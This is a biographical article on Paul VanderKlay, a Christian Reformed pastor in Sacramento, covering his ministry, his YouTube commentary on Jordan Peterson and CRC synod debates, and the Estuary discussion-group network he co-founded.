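# Paul VanderKlay: Christian Reformed pastor, YouTube commentator and co-founder of Estuary

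## Training and ministry in the Christian Reformed Church

Paul VanderKlay (also spelled Vander Klay) is a minister in the Christian Reformed Church (CRC) and the pastor of Living Stones, a small congregation in Sacramento, California. People outside his denomination know him for his YouTube channel, where he began commenting on the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson's Bible lectures in late 2017, and for Estuary, a network of discussion groups that grew from the channel. Young Heretics (2023), a podcast whose host considers him a friend, introduced him as "a rather unwitting YouTube sensation". Before his YouTube commentary, he had spent most of his working life in mission and parish work.

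### The denomination

Dutch Calvinist immigrants founded the Christian Reformed Church (CRC) in 1857. It belongs to the Reformed branch of Protestantism, which descends from John Calvin and holds to written confessions of faith. The CRC's confessions are the Belgic Confession, the Heidelberg Catechism and the Canons of Dort, all from the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. The denomination's rule book binds its officebearers, the people who run the church, to these texts. The *Church Order* (1987) required each of them to sign a statement of agreement with the church's doctrine, and the *Church Order* (2020) keeps this requirement but calls the statement the Covenant for Officebearers. In *Looking Back—Seeing Forward*, an essay written around the denomination's 150th anniversary, Van Gelder placed two-thirds of the CRC in the United States and one-third in Canada, and found Calvin's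 Geneva reforms still visible in its rules.

Three kinds of assembly govern the Christian Reformed Church. Each congregation has a council made up of its minister, elders and deacons. The elders oversee the teaching and the pastor, while the deacons handle money and help for people in need. The congregations of a region form a classis, and each classis sends delegates to synod, the yearly general assembly that settles doctrine and church rules. Christianity Today's *Denominational Scene* (1990) reported, for example, that synod delegates of the church, which then had 314,000 members, voted 99 to 84 to let congregations decide whether women could serve as elders and ministers. But no woman could be ordained before 1992, when another synod would have to agree to remove the word "male" from the Church Order.

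### From Paterson to Sacramento

VanderKlay has spent nearly all his life inside the institutions of the Christian Reformed Church (CRC). In *Paul VanderKlay*, his profile on the denomination's discussion site, the CRC Network, he writes that he grew up in an urban church plant (a newly started congregation) and went to Eastern Christian, a school in New Jersey. The church plant was Northside Community Chapel in Paterson, which his father started and served for 36 years, according to The Banner, the denomination's magazine. VanderKlay calls that setting the context of his own formation. He earned a bachelor's degree in history at Calvin College and a Master of Divinity, the usual professional degree for ministers, at Calvin Seminary, both CRC schools. He had no early plan to be a pastor. In Unfolding the Soul's *Service Paul vanderKlay*, an undated interview preserved in a rough machine transcript,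 he says he settled on theological study only in his fourth year of college.

After seminary, VanderKlay worked in the Dominican Republic for Christian Reformed World Missions, then the CRC's overseas mission agency. He stayed six years, travelling the country to work with Haitian pastors. The CRC had been sending missionaries there since the 1970s, and the church they founded grew from 11 congregations to more than 150 by 1990, many of them in Haitian communities on rural plantations, according to MDWiki's *Christian Reformed Church of the Dominican Republic*. VanderKlay says he would rather have had an academic's life, but he enjoyed being among people with almost no schooling.

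VanderKlay remembers money as the difficult part of his missionary work in the Dominican Republic. In North America he had a lower-middle-class standard of living, and some members of his church had much more than he did. In the Dominican Republic, a missionary's modest salary made him rich. He could pay for a gifted young person's education, but the village might then lose a future leader. When an old pastor kept returning to hospital for treatment that extended his life by a week or two each time, VanderKlay offered the family a fixed sum to spend on either the hospital or the funeral, and they chose the funeral. He doesn't claim to have found the right rule, and his worry about when help does harm recurs throughout his account of Sacramento.

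On his return to North America he had two offers, one from an established church in the Midwest and one from Living Stones in Sacramento. He says Sacramento "looked like more fun", and the church resembled that of his childhood. Neither the profile nor the interview gives a year for his degrees, his ordination or his call (a congregation's formal invitation to a minister). In the interview he says he has known one of the church's neighbours for about as long as he has been there, which he puts at about 25 years, and he mentions a conversation that took place before Covid. If both recollections are accurate, he arrived between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, and went to the Dominican Republic about six years or more before that.

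Living Stones, the first CRC congregation in the Sacramento area, organised in 1963 in a new suburb that has since become lower middle class and ethnically mixed. Len Vander Zee, a retired CRC pastor, visited for *California Dreaming*, an undated column in The Banner. He found a homeless man camping at the door of VanderKlay's study, and the man and VanderKlay knew each other well. Vander Zee described the congregation as relatively poor, diverse and undereducated, and VanderKlay as an intellectual who preached unusually deep sermons on books such as Judges. Vander Zee was praising a colleague in a denominational magazine, but the detail about the homeless man matches VanderKlay's own account of his weeks.

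The Christian Reformed Church's directory entry for Living Stones, last updated in 2025, gives an attendance of about 30 and a membership of 44. In the undated interview, VanderKlay put the church's yearly budget at about $125,000, most of it for his salary and the building. He still seems to be its pastor. The podcast page for *CRCNA Synod 2026 First Thoughts* (Vander Klay, 2026), an episode of 14 May 2026, describes him as a CRC minister and directs donations in support of his work to Living Stones. He told Unfolding the Soul that he expected to retire in seven or eight years and that, if the church grew, he would like to hire a young pastor and train them to take over.

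### Church planting, classis work and writing

For much of his time in Sacramento he also worked for the wider denomination. According to his profile, he planted churches with Kevin Adams, the pastor of Granite Springs church in nearby Lincoln, ran a Leadership Development Network to train church leaders, and served for almost ten years on the Board of Home Missions, which oversaw the CRC's efforts to start and support churches in North America. Again he gives no dates.

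Local pastors continued planting churches through "the cluster", a monthly meeting where they shared plans and problems. In comments on the CRC Network, VanderKlay called it an incubator for church planting and looked forward to the area having enough congregations to form its own classis. When Vander Zee visited, Granite Springs had around 300 worshippers and Christ Church in Davis, a university town, had about a hundred. Another plant then in preparation would have brought the area's total to seven. The Christian Reformed Church's *Changes in 2026 Church Directory* (2026) later listed Sacramento City Life among the congregations that had disbanded.

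This experience made him an advocate for the classis. In *Who is Paul Vander Klay and What's He Hoping to Do?*, the post that introduced him as a Network blogger, he called it the least supported and most neglected level of the CRC's structure, and said his own, Classis Central California, had played a vital part in the Sacramento church plants. *Classis*, a post on the CRC's Network that VanderKlay appears to have written, since he answered its readers as its author would, explains the reasoning. It argues that the CRC has no megachurches able to take on a whole city's problems, but that a classis of many congregations in different neighbourhoods could do more than any single large church if its members took it seriously enough. He advised anyone who wanted influence in a classis to join a committee, attend every meeting and drink coffee with people.

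VanderKlay wrote a lot before he made videos. Besides his Network posts, he kept a personal blog and argued on CRC Voices, an online forum for members of the denomination. Some of his writing dealt with ministers' professional concerns, such as Article 17, the provision of the Church Order under which a minister and a congregation can part, often after a conflict. The denomination's placement service asked both sides to disclose any such separation, and VanderKlay thought this preserved the stigma that the article was meant to remove. He suggested that the only cure might be for churches to use the article more.

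In a longer comment built around a blog post from November 2013, about four years before his YouTube channel existed, VanderKlay addresses anxiety in the CRC about its future. He distinguishes the "Denomination", the community of about a thousand congregations, from the "denomination", the head office in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and argues that the community matters more and will last longer. He thinks members are wrong to look to the head office for rescue, because the work happens in local churches and the office can do little beyond helping them share money and information. He calmly tells readers to expect loss ("We will lose a lot and it will hurt") and recommends mission suited to each place, along with new congregations, which he calls "R&D labs" for problems that nobody is clever enough to solve in advance.

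### How he understands the work

VanderKlay gives his fullest account of a pastor's job in *Pastor Paul VanderKlay on the Christian Reformed Church*, an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen for the website Canadian Atheist. He says Christians believe that the Holy Spirit, not the pastor, makes Christians and churches, so a pastor's main task is to avoid getting in the way. The visible part of the job is preaching, teaching and caring for people. The less visible part, and often the most important in his view, is "stewarding a culture", by which he means making the many small decisions about what to accept and what to refuse that slowly shape a church.

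In an interview with Unfolding the Soul, VanderKlay describes how he responds to people who come to his office for help. He gives food more readily than cash, and helps people he knows more readily than strangers, because he has a better idea of what the help will do. He sends requests for rent to the deacons so that nobody gets money by being friends with the pastor. At one point the deacons limited help for non-members to once a year, and one man noted the date and called again a year later. VanderKlay no longer expects some of the long-term homeless people around the church to recover. He takes what he calls a "hospice posture" toward them, visiting them, driving them to hospital and keeping up the relationship. The successes he counts are modest and usually the work of the whole congregation. For example, the women of the church helped a member with schizophrenia live a settled life among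 friends for about twenty years.

VanderKlay told Jacobsen that his congregation was "small and mostly old", so he conducted more funerals than weddings, and he prefers funerals. He says that emotions at a wedding run in every direction, while people at a funeral are ready to sit still and consider how they are spending the time they have left. He sees nostalgia as the danger at funerals and tries to tell the truth about the dead.

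When Jacobsen asked how the New Testament guides his church, VanderKlay said that CRC books from before the 1960s presented everything in the denomination as a direct expression of the New Testament. Members could be this confident because most of them lived in closed communities of their own kind. During the Second World War they shared barracks with Baptists, Mormons, Jews, Catholics and atheists, and afterwards they shared universities and suburbs with them. They discovered that every group claimed to be applying the Bible simply and clearly, and they became more aware of how much of their own practice was Dutch. VanderKlay thinks pluralism usually produces a new level of naivety rather than wisdom, and he said it brought the CRC both ideas borrowed from other American churches and a new scepticism.

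This explains the loss of certainty better than the loss of members. The CRC still had 314,000 people in 1990, forty-five years after the war, so the mixing cannot have driven members away quickly. He is more guarded about why North American churches in general have shrunk. He lists the common explanations (science, affluence, the church's own corruption) and says it is probably all of them and "more than we can know". He develops two points further. He argues that the last fifty years have produced ways of filling a day that earlier generations could hardly imagine, and that churches that had long concentrated on the next life were caught "flatfooted" once most Westerners could count on eighty fairly safe years in this one. He also insists that the decline is regional, with Christianity growing almost everywhere else, and thinks that it does best from below, away from privilege. This is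 a working pastor's reading of his situation, given without figures, and it leaves open what would change the trend.

### What he carried to YouTube

VanderKlay told Jacobsen that the frontier between "church" and "not-church" is always moving and never empty, and his YouTube channel put him on that frontier. The Banner's *CRC Pastor Meets Psychologist Jordan Peterson in Video Conversation* (2018) quotes him wondering whether Peterson was reaching people with whom the church had "zero traction", and saying it was his calling to "respond to seekers and skeptics and believers in a serious way". He told Unfolding the Soul that he worries less about people who already attend a church, because they have a pastor. Christian viewers sometimes ask him for more Christian material, and he replies that YouTube has plenty.

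VanderKlay brought two habits from parish ministry to his YouTube commentary. The first is looking for examples to illustrate ideas. He says that congregations forget abstract theology and remember stories, but that a pastor cannot use his own members' troubles in a sermon, and that books of ready-made illustrations are "gross". Public arguments between well-known people gave him real examples that he could discuss by name. The second habit is looking after a community's culture. People in a church learn how to treat one another by watching others, and he hopes viewers will learn the same way from his recorded conversations with people who disagree with him.

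VanderKlay's concern for the denomination continued in his online work. He comments on synod and says that he has mentored young CRC pastors, first through his blog and then through his YouTube channel, on evangelism, secularisation and the "meaning crisis". The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke uses that term for a widespread loss of purpose and connection in modern societies. VanderKlay calls his recorded conversations an extension of pastoral care. He says he may be a sort of pastor to viewers who have none, but that a real pastoral relationship is very difficult to have over the internet, and he hopes that everyone who watches has a local church.

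## The YouTube channel, from Jordan Peterson to church politics

Jordan Peterson was teaching psychology at the University of Toronto when he became famous in 2016 for opposing a bill that added gender identity and gender expression to Canada's human rights law. In 2017 he began a series of fifteen public lectures on the psychological significance of the Bible and posted them on YouTube. By April 2018 the first had 1.9 million views, according to The Banner. Peterson read the Bible's stories through evolutionary theory and the psychology of Carl Jung, and drew lessons from them about suffering and responsibility. *Jordan Peterson's spiritual appeal*, an undated column in the American evangelical magazine WORLD, quotes his definition of God as "the highest value in the hierarchy of values".

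Peterson's own religious beliefs were unclear. When a Toronto journalist asked whether he believed in God, he said the proper response was no, "but I'm afraid he might exist" (Christianity Today, 2018). He admired Jesus's teaching and sacrifice but did not profess belief in the resurrection.

VanderKlay was struck by the crowds. He told WORLD that friends of his had churches in Toronto with plenty of empty seats, while people were paying $30 each to hear Peterson "ramble about the Bible". He also read comments from atheists and agnostics who said the lectures had made them want to learn about Christianity. He told The Banner that his "big question" was how God could be using a man whose "connection with Christianity is ambiguous" to start what might become a revival among people who resist church. He also wondered whether he could have a part in it.

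### How the channel began

VanderKlay gave a more personal account to the journalist Dan Sherven. He had seen people he loved lose their faith and felt he had to do something to keep his own, so he began rereading *Miracles*, C.S. Lewis's defence of the supernatural, two or three times a year. When Peterson became well known, VanderKlay wanted him to read the book and thought of posting him a copy, but then remembered how many books he had been given and never read himself. At a small Peterson event in San Francisco, he noticed a stack of books other people had brought as gifts. He decided on what he calls "a much more subtle form of colonization". He thought he would probably have to win over other people to reach Peterson, and YouTube seemed a good place to have those conversations.

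He started with a plan to persuade, and he has never hidden it. But he also has his own reason to listen to sceptics. He told Sherven that an atheist's questions about prayer, the Bible and the resurrection are "in me" as well. He compared modern doubt to the infection in the television series *The Walking Dead*, which everyone carries. He thought the New Atheists, writers including Richard Dawkins and Sam Harris who attacked religion in the 2000s, were only letting members of his own "consciousness congregation" speak in public.

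The Peterson commentary that made VanderKlay's name dates from late 2017, but accounts differ on when the channel started. The Banner's 2018 report puts the first Peterson commentary in November 2017, while a biography that VanderKlay supplied to another podcast says he has run the channel since December 2017. The Banner's *What Is ‘Estuary’ All About*, from September 2023, gives 2009 as the starting date and describes the channel as a response to Peterson, who was not yet a public figure that year. VanderKlay may have opened the account in 2009 and begun commenting on Peterson in the last weeks of 2017.

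### The conversation of 3 April 2018

On 3 April 2018, about five months after he began, VanderKlay talked to Peterson by video call. Peterson used to offer his financial supporters a 30-minute call as a perk. One supporter, who also subscribed to VanderKlay's channel and had spoken with him a few times, gave him the slot and arranged the call. They discussed Peterson's appeal, the resurrection of Jesus and C.S. Lewis, whose work VanderKlay had wanted to bring to Peterson's attention from the start. VanderKlay recorded the conversation and shared it. The Banner reported the call a week later and listed these topics, but did not give Peterson's answers.

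Other people soon began mentioning the call when they introduced VanderKlay. A year later the theology podcast Deep Talks (2019) said his videos had caught the attention of Peterson, "who came on Paul's program". A viewer had in fact given VanderKlay their own half-hour with Peterson, though this wording implies that Peterson sought him out. The gift suggests how attached some of the audience already was to VanderKlay. Deep Talks also called him the pastor of the "Intellectual Dark Web", a nickname for a group of commentators, including Peterson, who saw themselves as shut out of mainstream debate.

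It is hard to say how much the call helped the channel grow. An undated WORLD article reported almost 7,900 subscribers, at a time when the Sacramento meetup for Peterson's listeners was already running, and an undated piece by Sherven reported more than 20,000. Neither figure can be tied to the weeks around the call, and Peterson's fame was growing quickly in the same period.

### Asking what Peterson means

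VanderKlay told The Banner that many Christians "click into refutation mode" when they hear Peterson say something that sounds wrong. His example was Peterson's claim that "the sovereignty of the individual" should be the supreme moral value. Reformed Christians are especially likely to object, because their theology gives sovereignty to God. VanderKlay preferred to put off objecting and "dig deeper to try to see what he actually means by it".

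When he did, he found something close to the Christian doctrine of the image of God, the teaching in Genesis that God made human beings in his own likeness. Christians commonly take it to mean that each person has a worth no ruler can remove. Peterson seemed to VanderKlay to be describing much the same thing in his own words, although the ideas were "not always a perfect match". One likely mismatch is that in the Christian doctrine a person's worth comes from God, whereas someone can hold Peterson's principle without believing in God. VanderKlay's approach leaves room for that disagreement, but only after the two sides have found out what they share.

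Other Christians had less patience with Peterson. In The Gospel Coalition's *How to Understand the Jordan Peterson Phenomenon*, Joe Carter warned that he could be "dangerous". Patheos' *5 Lessons Jordan Peterson Has Taught the Church* (2019), a sympathetic blog post, summarises Carter's portrayal of Peterson as a humanist pied piper leading people astray. In *Jordan Peterson Agonizes Over How to Answer a Question About God* (2018), the psychologist Warren Throckmorton could not follow what Peterson was saying about God, and thought he used the defence "It all depends on what you mean" only when it suited him.

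Carter and Throckmorton were writing about Peterson, but their complaints also apply to VanderKlay's way of reading him. If Throckmorton is right that Peterson has no clear meaning, a generous interpreter may supply one, probably close to what the interpreter already believes. According to the Patheos blogger, VanderKlay thinks churches have been slow to respond because they hesitate to face the weaknesses Peterson may have exposed in them. To welcome his listeners, they would have to ask why those people had not come before, or why they had left. This is a fair point about churches, but it doesn't answer Throckmorton. A better answer is that VanderKlay's project depends less on Peterson being coherent than on his listeners having questions about God, and VanderKlay had plenty of evidence in his inbox that they did.

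The evidence on Carter's worry about where Peterson leads people is anecdotal. The Patheos blogger thought events had contradicted Carter, and mentioned a few fans who had converted or were seriously considering it. VanderKlay said that he "could not have asked for a better men's ministry". People who had left the church for good because of Peterson would have had less reason to write to a pastor or a Christian blogger, so neither VanderKlay nor the blogger was well placed to count them.

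### Commentary, rando conversations and interviews

Most of VanderKlay's output is commentary on other people's videos. At first, whenever Peterson uploaded a lecture or an interview, VanderKlay uploaded a video discussing it from a Reformed pastor's point of view. WORLD reported that he had found no other Bible-believing Christian going through Peterson's ideas point by point. He later discussed other speakers in the same way. In the 31 March episode *Eric Weinstein and Jordan Hall* (Vander Klay, 2025), he contrasted "two opposing directions to save the world". He drew on a speech by Weinstein, a mathematician and podcaster, at the conference of the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship, a forum associated with Peterson, and on a video in which Hall, an online thinker, argued that the truth of Christianity is not found in apologetics, the reasoned defence of the faith. VanderKlay had attended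 one of the forum's gatherings, according to The Creed and Culture Podcast.

VanderKlay's commentary occasionally touches on artificial intelligence. In an episode of 10 October 2026, "Can Rules Save the World?", he discussed another thinker's argument that no set of rules can cover every situation. An ambiguous rule needs a second rule to settle when it applies, the second needs a third, and so on without end. In the transcript excerpt on Pod Engine's *Paul VanderKlay's Podcast*, he adds that people have noticed this problem while developing robots and AI, because these machines strictly follow their code, "but you can't code the world". The remark applies better to hand-written programs than to current AI models, which learn most of their behaviour from examples.

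His second format is the rando conversation, a recorded talk with an ordinary member of the audience, whom the community calls a "rando". The notes under his episodes include a link for booking a one-on-one conversation, so guests need neither a following nor a book to promote. The Patheos blogger, who did not always agree with VanderKlay, valued the channel partly for these talks with Peterson fans from many countries, and advised pastors to set aside time to listen to some. The blogger's favourite was with a young volunteer fireman in the Netherlands who had been reading one C.S. Lewis book after another.

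VanderKlay also wants viewers to talk to one another. In a channel description reposted by Upcarta, he writes that a good comment section lets people "actually have a conversation", and that he doesn't mind negative comments if they are productive.

He also interviews writers and scholars, including the British theologian Alastair Roberts and Kristin Kobes Du Mez, a historian at Calvin University. VanderKlay (2019), in *Alastair Roberts on Jordan Peterson, Social Justice and Gender in the Church*, explained that he first noticed Roberts through a blog post connecting Peterson with Lewis. The Patheos blogger counted Roberts among Peterson's more insightful Christian readers. On 5 August 2020, VanderKlay published a conversation with Du Mez about *Jesus and John Wayne*, her critical history of white American evangelicals and their ideals of manhood. Du Mez (2020) lists the conversation among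 the media appearances on her website. She is a sharp critic of the appeals to masculinity that many Christians admired in Peterson.

### Episodes and audience

VanderKlay publishes nearly one podcast episode a day. The podcast, the audio version of the channel, had 2,145 episodes and 1.8 million downloads on 29 October 2024. By 3 May 2026, about 18 months later, it had added 522 episodes, for a total of 2,667, and had 2.2 million downloads. The count was 2,380 on 2 July 2025, and the rate was nearly the same before and after that date. In October 2026 he was still releasing episodes on consecutive days.

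Downloads average about 825 per episode. This modest figure excludes views on YouTube, where the channel began and where some early videos drew tens of thousands. It also doesn't measure how many different people listen, because someone who downloads every episode adds about 29 downloads to the total each month.

The Banner gave the most recent dated figure for the YouTube channel, about 26,400 subscribers in September 2023. That is more than three times WORLD's early count, though it is now over three years old. WORLD compared its count with the roughly 50 people, mostly elderly, who came to Living Stones on a Sunday, and reported that some viewers had started visiting the church. These visitors did not lead to long-term growth, since the later directory figure was only about 30.

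### Commentary on synod

VanderKlay also makes videos about the CRC, which are closer to reporting on an institution from inside it. Their main subject has been the denomination's dispute over same-sex relationships. A 1973 CRC report described homosexual activity as sinful, but not homosexual orientation. In the following decades, some congregations welcomed members in same-sex marriages, and a few ordained them as deacons. In 2016 synod appointed a committee to study the biblical theology of sexuality.

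On 15 June 2022, synod voted on the committee's report and, by 123 to 53, gave the church's opposition to homosexual sex the status of confession, according to Christianity Today's *Christian Reformed Church Brings LGBT Stance Into Faith Statement* (2022). The Heidelberg Catechism, one of the church's three historic confessions, teaches that God condemns all "unchastity". Synod ruled that the word covers homosexual sex, along with adultery, premarital sex, polyamory and pornography. None of the three confessions explicitly mentions same-sex relations.

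Reformed Journal's *Sex Confession and Discernment* (2022) explained that this change allowed synod to act against ministers, elders and deacons who openly dissented, and against others whose jobs required them to agree with the confessions, such as professors at Calvin University. The previous December, a third of Calvin's faculty had signed a letter of concern about the report. Du Mez, VanderKlay's guest two years earlier, told a reporter that many people were "polishing their CVs".

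VanderKlay had been expecting the vote. In *A God of Confusion?* and a companion post, the pseudonymous blogger bionicmosquito (2022) followed his response and recalled that VanderKlay had shown sadness in earlier videos because he knew the issue would tear the denomination apart. VanderKlay released at least three videos on the result. In the third, he called for a "confessional conversation" that might help the CRC sort out its future, and said each side was only repeating the same points.

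bionicmosquito agreed with that observation, and admitted to doing the same, but thought the proposal was hopeless. People can settle an argument only by appealing to something they both already accept. In the blogger's view one side of the dispute believed in objective truth and a created order while the other denied them, so any talks would turn into bargaining or shouting, and the only outcomes left were separation and war.

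The argument rests on a poor description of the CRC. Officebearers on both sides had signed the same three confessions, and many of the dissenters claimed to be interpreting the Bible, not abandoning it. Even Cedric Parsels, who reported on the 2024 synod for the Abide Project, which defends the traditional position, saw a good deal of theological agreement in the denomination. VanderKlay therefore had more common ground to work with than his critic allowed. But bionicmosquito's post has proved a better forecast than VanderKlay's proposal.

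By 2024 the argument had moved on to what should happen to congregations that would not comply. VanderKlay prepared his viewers for that year's synod with documents from both camps. The notes to his 8 May episode, *Will Terms of Service and Website Inclusion Statements Replace Individual Confession* (Vander Klay, 2024), link to the Abide Project's history of gravamina, which are formal objections to something in the confessions, and to a collection of statements by affirming churches, which accept same-sex relationships. A week later, in *CRC Synod 2024 Will Pick Up Where Synod 2023 Left Off* (Vander Klay, 2024), he pointed viewers to the new agenda and to a moment more than three hours into a recording of the previous year's debates.

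In June 2024, synod voted 134 to 50 to instruct affirming congregations to repent, retract their public statements and comply. Christianity Today's *CRC Tells LGBTQ-Affirming Congregations to Retract and Repent* (2024) reported that synod placed their pastors, elders and deacons on limited suspension and gave the churches a year to enter a discipline process or leave. At least 28 could leave. The order also covered congregations that had declared themselves "in protest" against the 2022 decision, and it barred leaders in the discipline process from arguing against the church's teaching, even in a personal capacity.

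Christianity Today quoted VanderKlay telling "thousands of viewers" that questions about same-sex marriage had hit the CRC hard, as they had many Protestant denominations. Unlike many of the others, he said, the CRC "seems to be maintaining a traditional track". He was describing the church's direction, not saying how he would have voted. His audience was large by the denomination's standards. The Banner (2022) had reported that synod's own webcast drew a record audience of about 1,050 for the sexuality debate.

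Outsiders also asked him to explain the dispute. On The Aaron Renn Show, VanderKlay discussed why a denomination that had been moving in a liberal direction, by ordaining women, for example, had turned to the right on sexuality. On *Episode 118* of Church and Main, he talked about the dispute and what it revealed about the wider culture.

After the 2024 vote, VanderKlay turned to the condition of the church that would remain. Within days of the synod, he discussed the supply of leaders in *The Challenge of Leadership Decline in the Christian Reformed Church. Synod 2024* (Vander Klay, 2024). On 22 August, he responded to a talk by Paul DeVries, the pastor of Brookside CRC, in *What Now After Synod?* (Vander Klay, 2024). The episode's subtitle gave VanderKlay's own view of the next task: "The CRC Needs to Figure Out its New Mission".

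## From a Sacramento meetup to the Estuary groups

In January 2018, about two months after his first Peterson commentary, VanderKlay proposed a group for Peterson's listeners in Sacramento. He used Meetup, a website for arranging in-person gatherings, and the group met at Living Stones. By April it had met three times, and VanderKlay told The Banner that it included Christians, atheists and people of other faiths. He said he would keep talking "as long as they keep coming", and would continue the group while it interested him or proved to be "fruitful ministry".

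Most of his audience lived too far away to attend the meetup, and talked instead in the comments under his videos and on Bridges of Meaning, a chat server on Discord. Estuary grew out of both the meetup and the server. Trouble on the server helps explain why a discussion group might want written rules.

### Bridges of Meaning

Petersonsphere's *This Little Corner Embodying the Logos Nick and Skyler* is a rough machine transcript of an undated conversation among three people from the community, one of whom had been an administrator of the server almost since it started. They don't name its founders or say when it began or how many members it had. But Nick, another of the three, described Covid as upsetting an existing culture, which suggests that the server was running by early 2020.

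Nick said that a "catalyst in the culture", presumably Peterson, was changing many people's lives, and that the server gave them somewhere to talk while it happened. He took the server's name literally and thought people should cross the bridge and settle on the other side, not build houses on it. Another speaker said that most of the people he talked to there arrived upset, with their lives in disorder, and that he had seen many of them get their lives back in order. His account of his own volunteer work is unverified, but it suggests that members used the server for more than talking about videos.

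According to Nick, the early server hardly needed rules. Many of the first members had recorded rando conversations with VanderKlay, sometimes hours long, so people knew one another's life stories before exchanging a message. Newcomers learned how to behave by joining in. Then VanderKlay recorded fewer of these conversations and more monologues, and the people who followed the link from his videos came to discuss ideas and knew much less about one another. Nick thought VanderKlay had been unintentionally leading the server through the kind of video he made. Elections and the pandemic brought in arguments from outside, and some forceful new members drew attention without adopting the manners of the earlier members.

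Nick could see the case for writing the old manners down, but he wasn't sure it would work. People who have to check each sentence against a rule become self-conscious, and he thought they learned better from someone already good at conversation. But a culture that exists only in the habits of ten or so regulars disappears when they leave, and anyone who wanted the same kind of conversation in another town would have to start without them. Estuary therefore wrote down a short set of rules.

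### VanderKlay's idea and Vandonk's push

Estuary's organisers credit VanderKlay with the idea. They say he developed the practice in his rando conversations, then in the Peterson meetups and on Bridges of Meaning, and that face-to-face groups came later. The Banner gives a larger role to John Vandonk (also spelled Van Donk), a former CRC pastor in Chino, California, who subscribed to VanderKlay's channel. It reports that Vandonk encouraged VanderKlay to find a way to improve on the disjointed discussion in comment sections, and that the two developed Estuary together.

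These accounts are compatible. VanderKlay had the audience and several years of practice, and Vandonk seems to have seen that other people could run such conversations if somebody showed them how. Vandonk has also done much of the organising. On the Chino church's page *What is estuary*, he offers to help anyone start a group and gives his email address. On Meetup, a group in Minnesota's Twin Cities describes Estuary as a network that both men created.

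Both Vandonk and VanderKlay wanted people to meet in person. Vandonk told Sherven that talking on the internet is "all good and well" but less constructive than it could be unless people also meet. VanderKlay was more critical of his own medium in *Authority Is Always Meant to Be Call and Response*, a recorded conversation with Jonathan Pageau, an Orthodox Christian icon carver who also runs a YouTube channel. He said that screens are a blessing with "a deception in them", because viewers may feel that he understands them when he can see only a camera. He didn't think that people could form a lasting community, with both authority and affection, unless they knew one another directly.

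The name comes from the place where a river meets the sea and fresh water mixes with salt. VanderKlay explained its religious meaning to Vervaeke in Petersonsphere's *Tensions and blurred boundaries*, another machine transcript, apparently of a conversation from the spring of 2022. Fresh water falls from the heavens, and salt water stands for the formless deep in Genesis, from which God brings order. Vervaeke already knew and admired the project but hadn't realised this. VanderKlay also told him that he would turn down a larger church or a denominational post because the new possibilities seemed closer to his calling.

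### How a meeting works

VanderKlay tends to call the format the Estuary protocol, while Vandonk prefers "the Estuary experience". The groups' short guide, *About the Estuary Experience*, describes two kinds of guest. Some belong to a church but are "de-constructing" (taking apart beliefs they grew up with) or have questions their church seldom discusses. Others have no Christian community and aren't ready to connect with a church, but they may be searching for meaning, or Peterson may have persuaded them that they ignore the Bible at their peril.

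A host should be open to unconventional ideas and willing to be wrong about many things. Hosts must also listen well enough to set an example, and put their own agenda aside for long enough to let guests test their own ideas at their own pace. The meeting then follows a fixed order:

1. If anyone is new, everybody gives their name and where they live, and explains what led them to the group and what they are looking for.
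2. Each person tells the others what has caught their attention since the last meeting. It can be intellectual (a book or a podcast), contextual (news from the neighbourhood or the country) or personal (a birth, a divorce, a new job). They can also comment on the group itself, down to the refreshments and whether it needs a new leader.
3. They go round again, and each person chooses the topic that the group could most usefully pursue.
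4. They discuss the chosen topic for the rest of the evening, without interruptions or crosstalk, and leave time for others to speak.

Anyone may pass.

Suppose eight people who already know one another meet for two hours. If each takes three minutes to offer a topic and one minute to choose, the two rounds last 32 minutes, which leaves 88 minutes to talk, or 11 minutes per person. With sixteen people, the rounds would take 64 minutes and leave each person three and a half minutes. This may be why the organisers of one local group on Meetup split it whenever more than eight people attend. Their meetings last about 90 minutes, so on the same assumptions eight people would have about 58 minutes to talk.

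Choosing a topic takes up more than a quarter of the evening, but by the time the discussion opens, everyone who wants to speak has done so twice. People also have a reason to listen in the first round, because they will have to choose from what they heard. The host doesn't need to prepare a lesson and can't easily impose one. A pastor who wants to discuss the resurrection must offer it as a topic like everybody else, and the group may well choose another.

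Some groups describe the same rounds more briefly. In Eventbrite's *Estuary Experience*, the organiser of a group in Austin, Texas, calls them "pitch → point → play". People pitch topics, point to the one they want, and then discuss the winner while a facilitator watches the time and the tone. Nobody may point to their own pitch. Without that rule, eight people could easily produce eight topics with one vote each. In Meetup's *St Catharines Estuary for the Meaning Crisis*, a group in Ontario calls the second round "plug" and chooses the topic by consensus.

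### From Chino to other churches

Vandonk started the Inland Empire Estuary in 2021 at CrossPoint, a large multilingual CRC congregation in Chino. The next year he and VanderKlay took the idea to the denomination. They were due to introduce Estuary to pastors on the morning of 17 June 2022, at a conference centre on Calvin University's campus in Grand Rapids. It was the day after synod closed and two days after its vote on homosexual sex. Resonate Global Mission, the CRC's mission agency, used The Network's *Estuary in Grand Rapids* to encourage people to attend. The four-hour programme was independent of synod, but the organisers welcomed delegates and suggested that they plan their travel so they could attend. Participants were to discuss how to talk with people at the edge of faith in a "pastorally sensitive and responsible" way.

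That August the two men went to Germany for the Bridges of Meaning Festival, where they introduced the format to newcomers and met people who already belonged to online or local groups. Pageau had advertised the festival in the notes to The Symbolic World's *Community and Self Improvement with Paul VanderKlay*. VanderKlay's channel drew many of the visitors, and he told The Banner that he was "somewhat of a celebrity", though only in one corner of the internet. According to Sherven, he and Vandonk then promoted Estuary in Holland, England and Ireland. Conferences followed in Thunder Bay, Ontario, in September 2022 and in Chino in May 2023.

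By September 2023, Estuary Hub, the network's website, listed 24 groups. Most were in the United States, with others in Canada, Australia, Germany and Greece. New leaders learned the process in an online group. VanderKlay still gave demonstrations, including one that August at a CRC congregation in Whitinsville, Massachusetts.

The figure of 24 is the latest dated total, and it is more than three years old. Estuaries were still meeting in 2026, but their organisers advertise them separately on Meetup, Eventbrite and church websites, so a few examples cannot show whether the network has grown. On Meetup, *Folsom Estuary* had 29 members in January 2026, and a group in Riverside, California, had 28 in May. These figures count people who joined the page, and probably fewer attend each meeting. Eventbrite lists ten events and 69 total attendees for the Austin organiser, or about seven per meeting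 if all ten were Estuary meetings. At least one group, in St Catharines, has stopped and had to relaunch.

The hosts have become more varied. The Austin group meets at St. George's Episcopal Church, and its spring 2026 listing ran from April to May. The Riverside group meets twice a month in a Unitarian Universalist church, whose tradition requires no creed. St. Luke's, an Anglican church, holds its Estuary after Sunday worship and provides food and drink, according to its page *A Conversation Group for Everyone*, which was online in February 2026. None of these churches has an obvious reason to recruit for the Christian Reformed Church.

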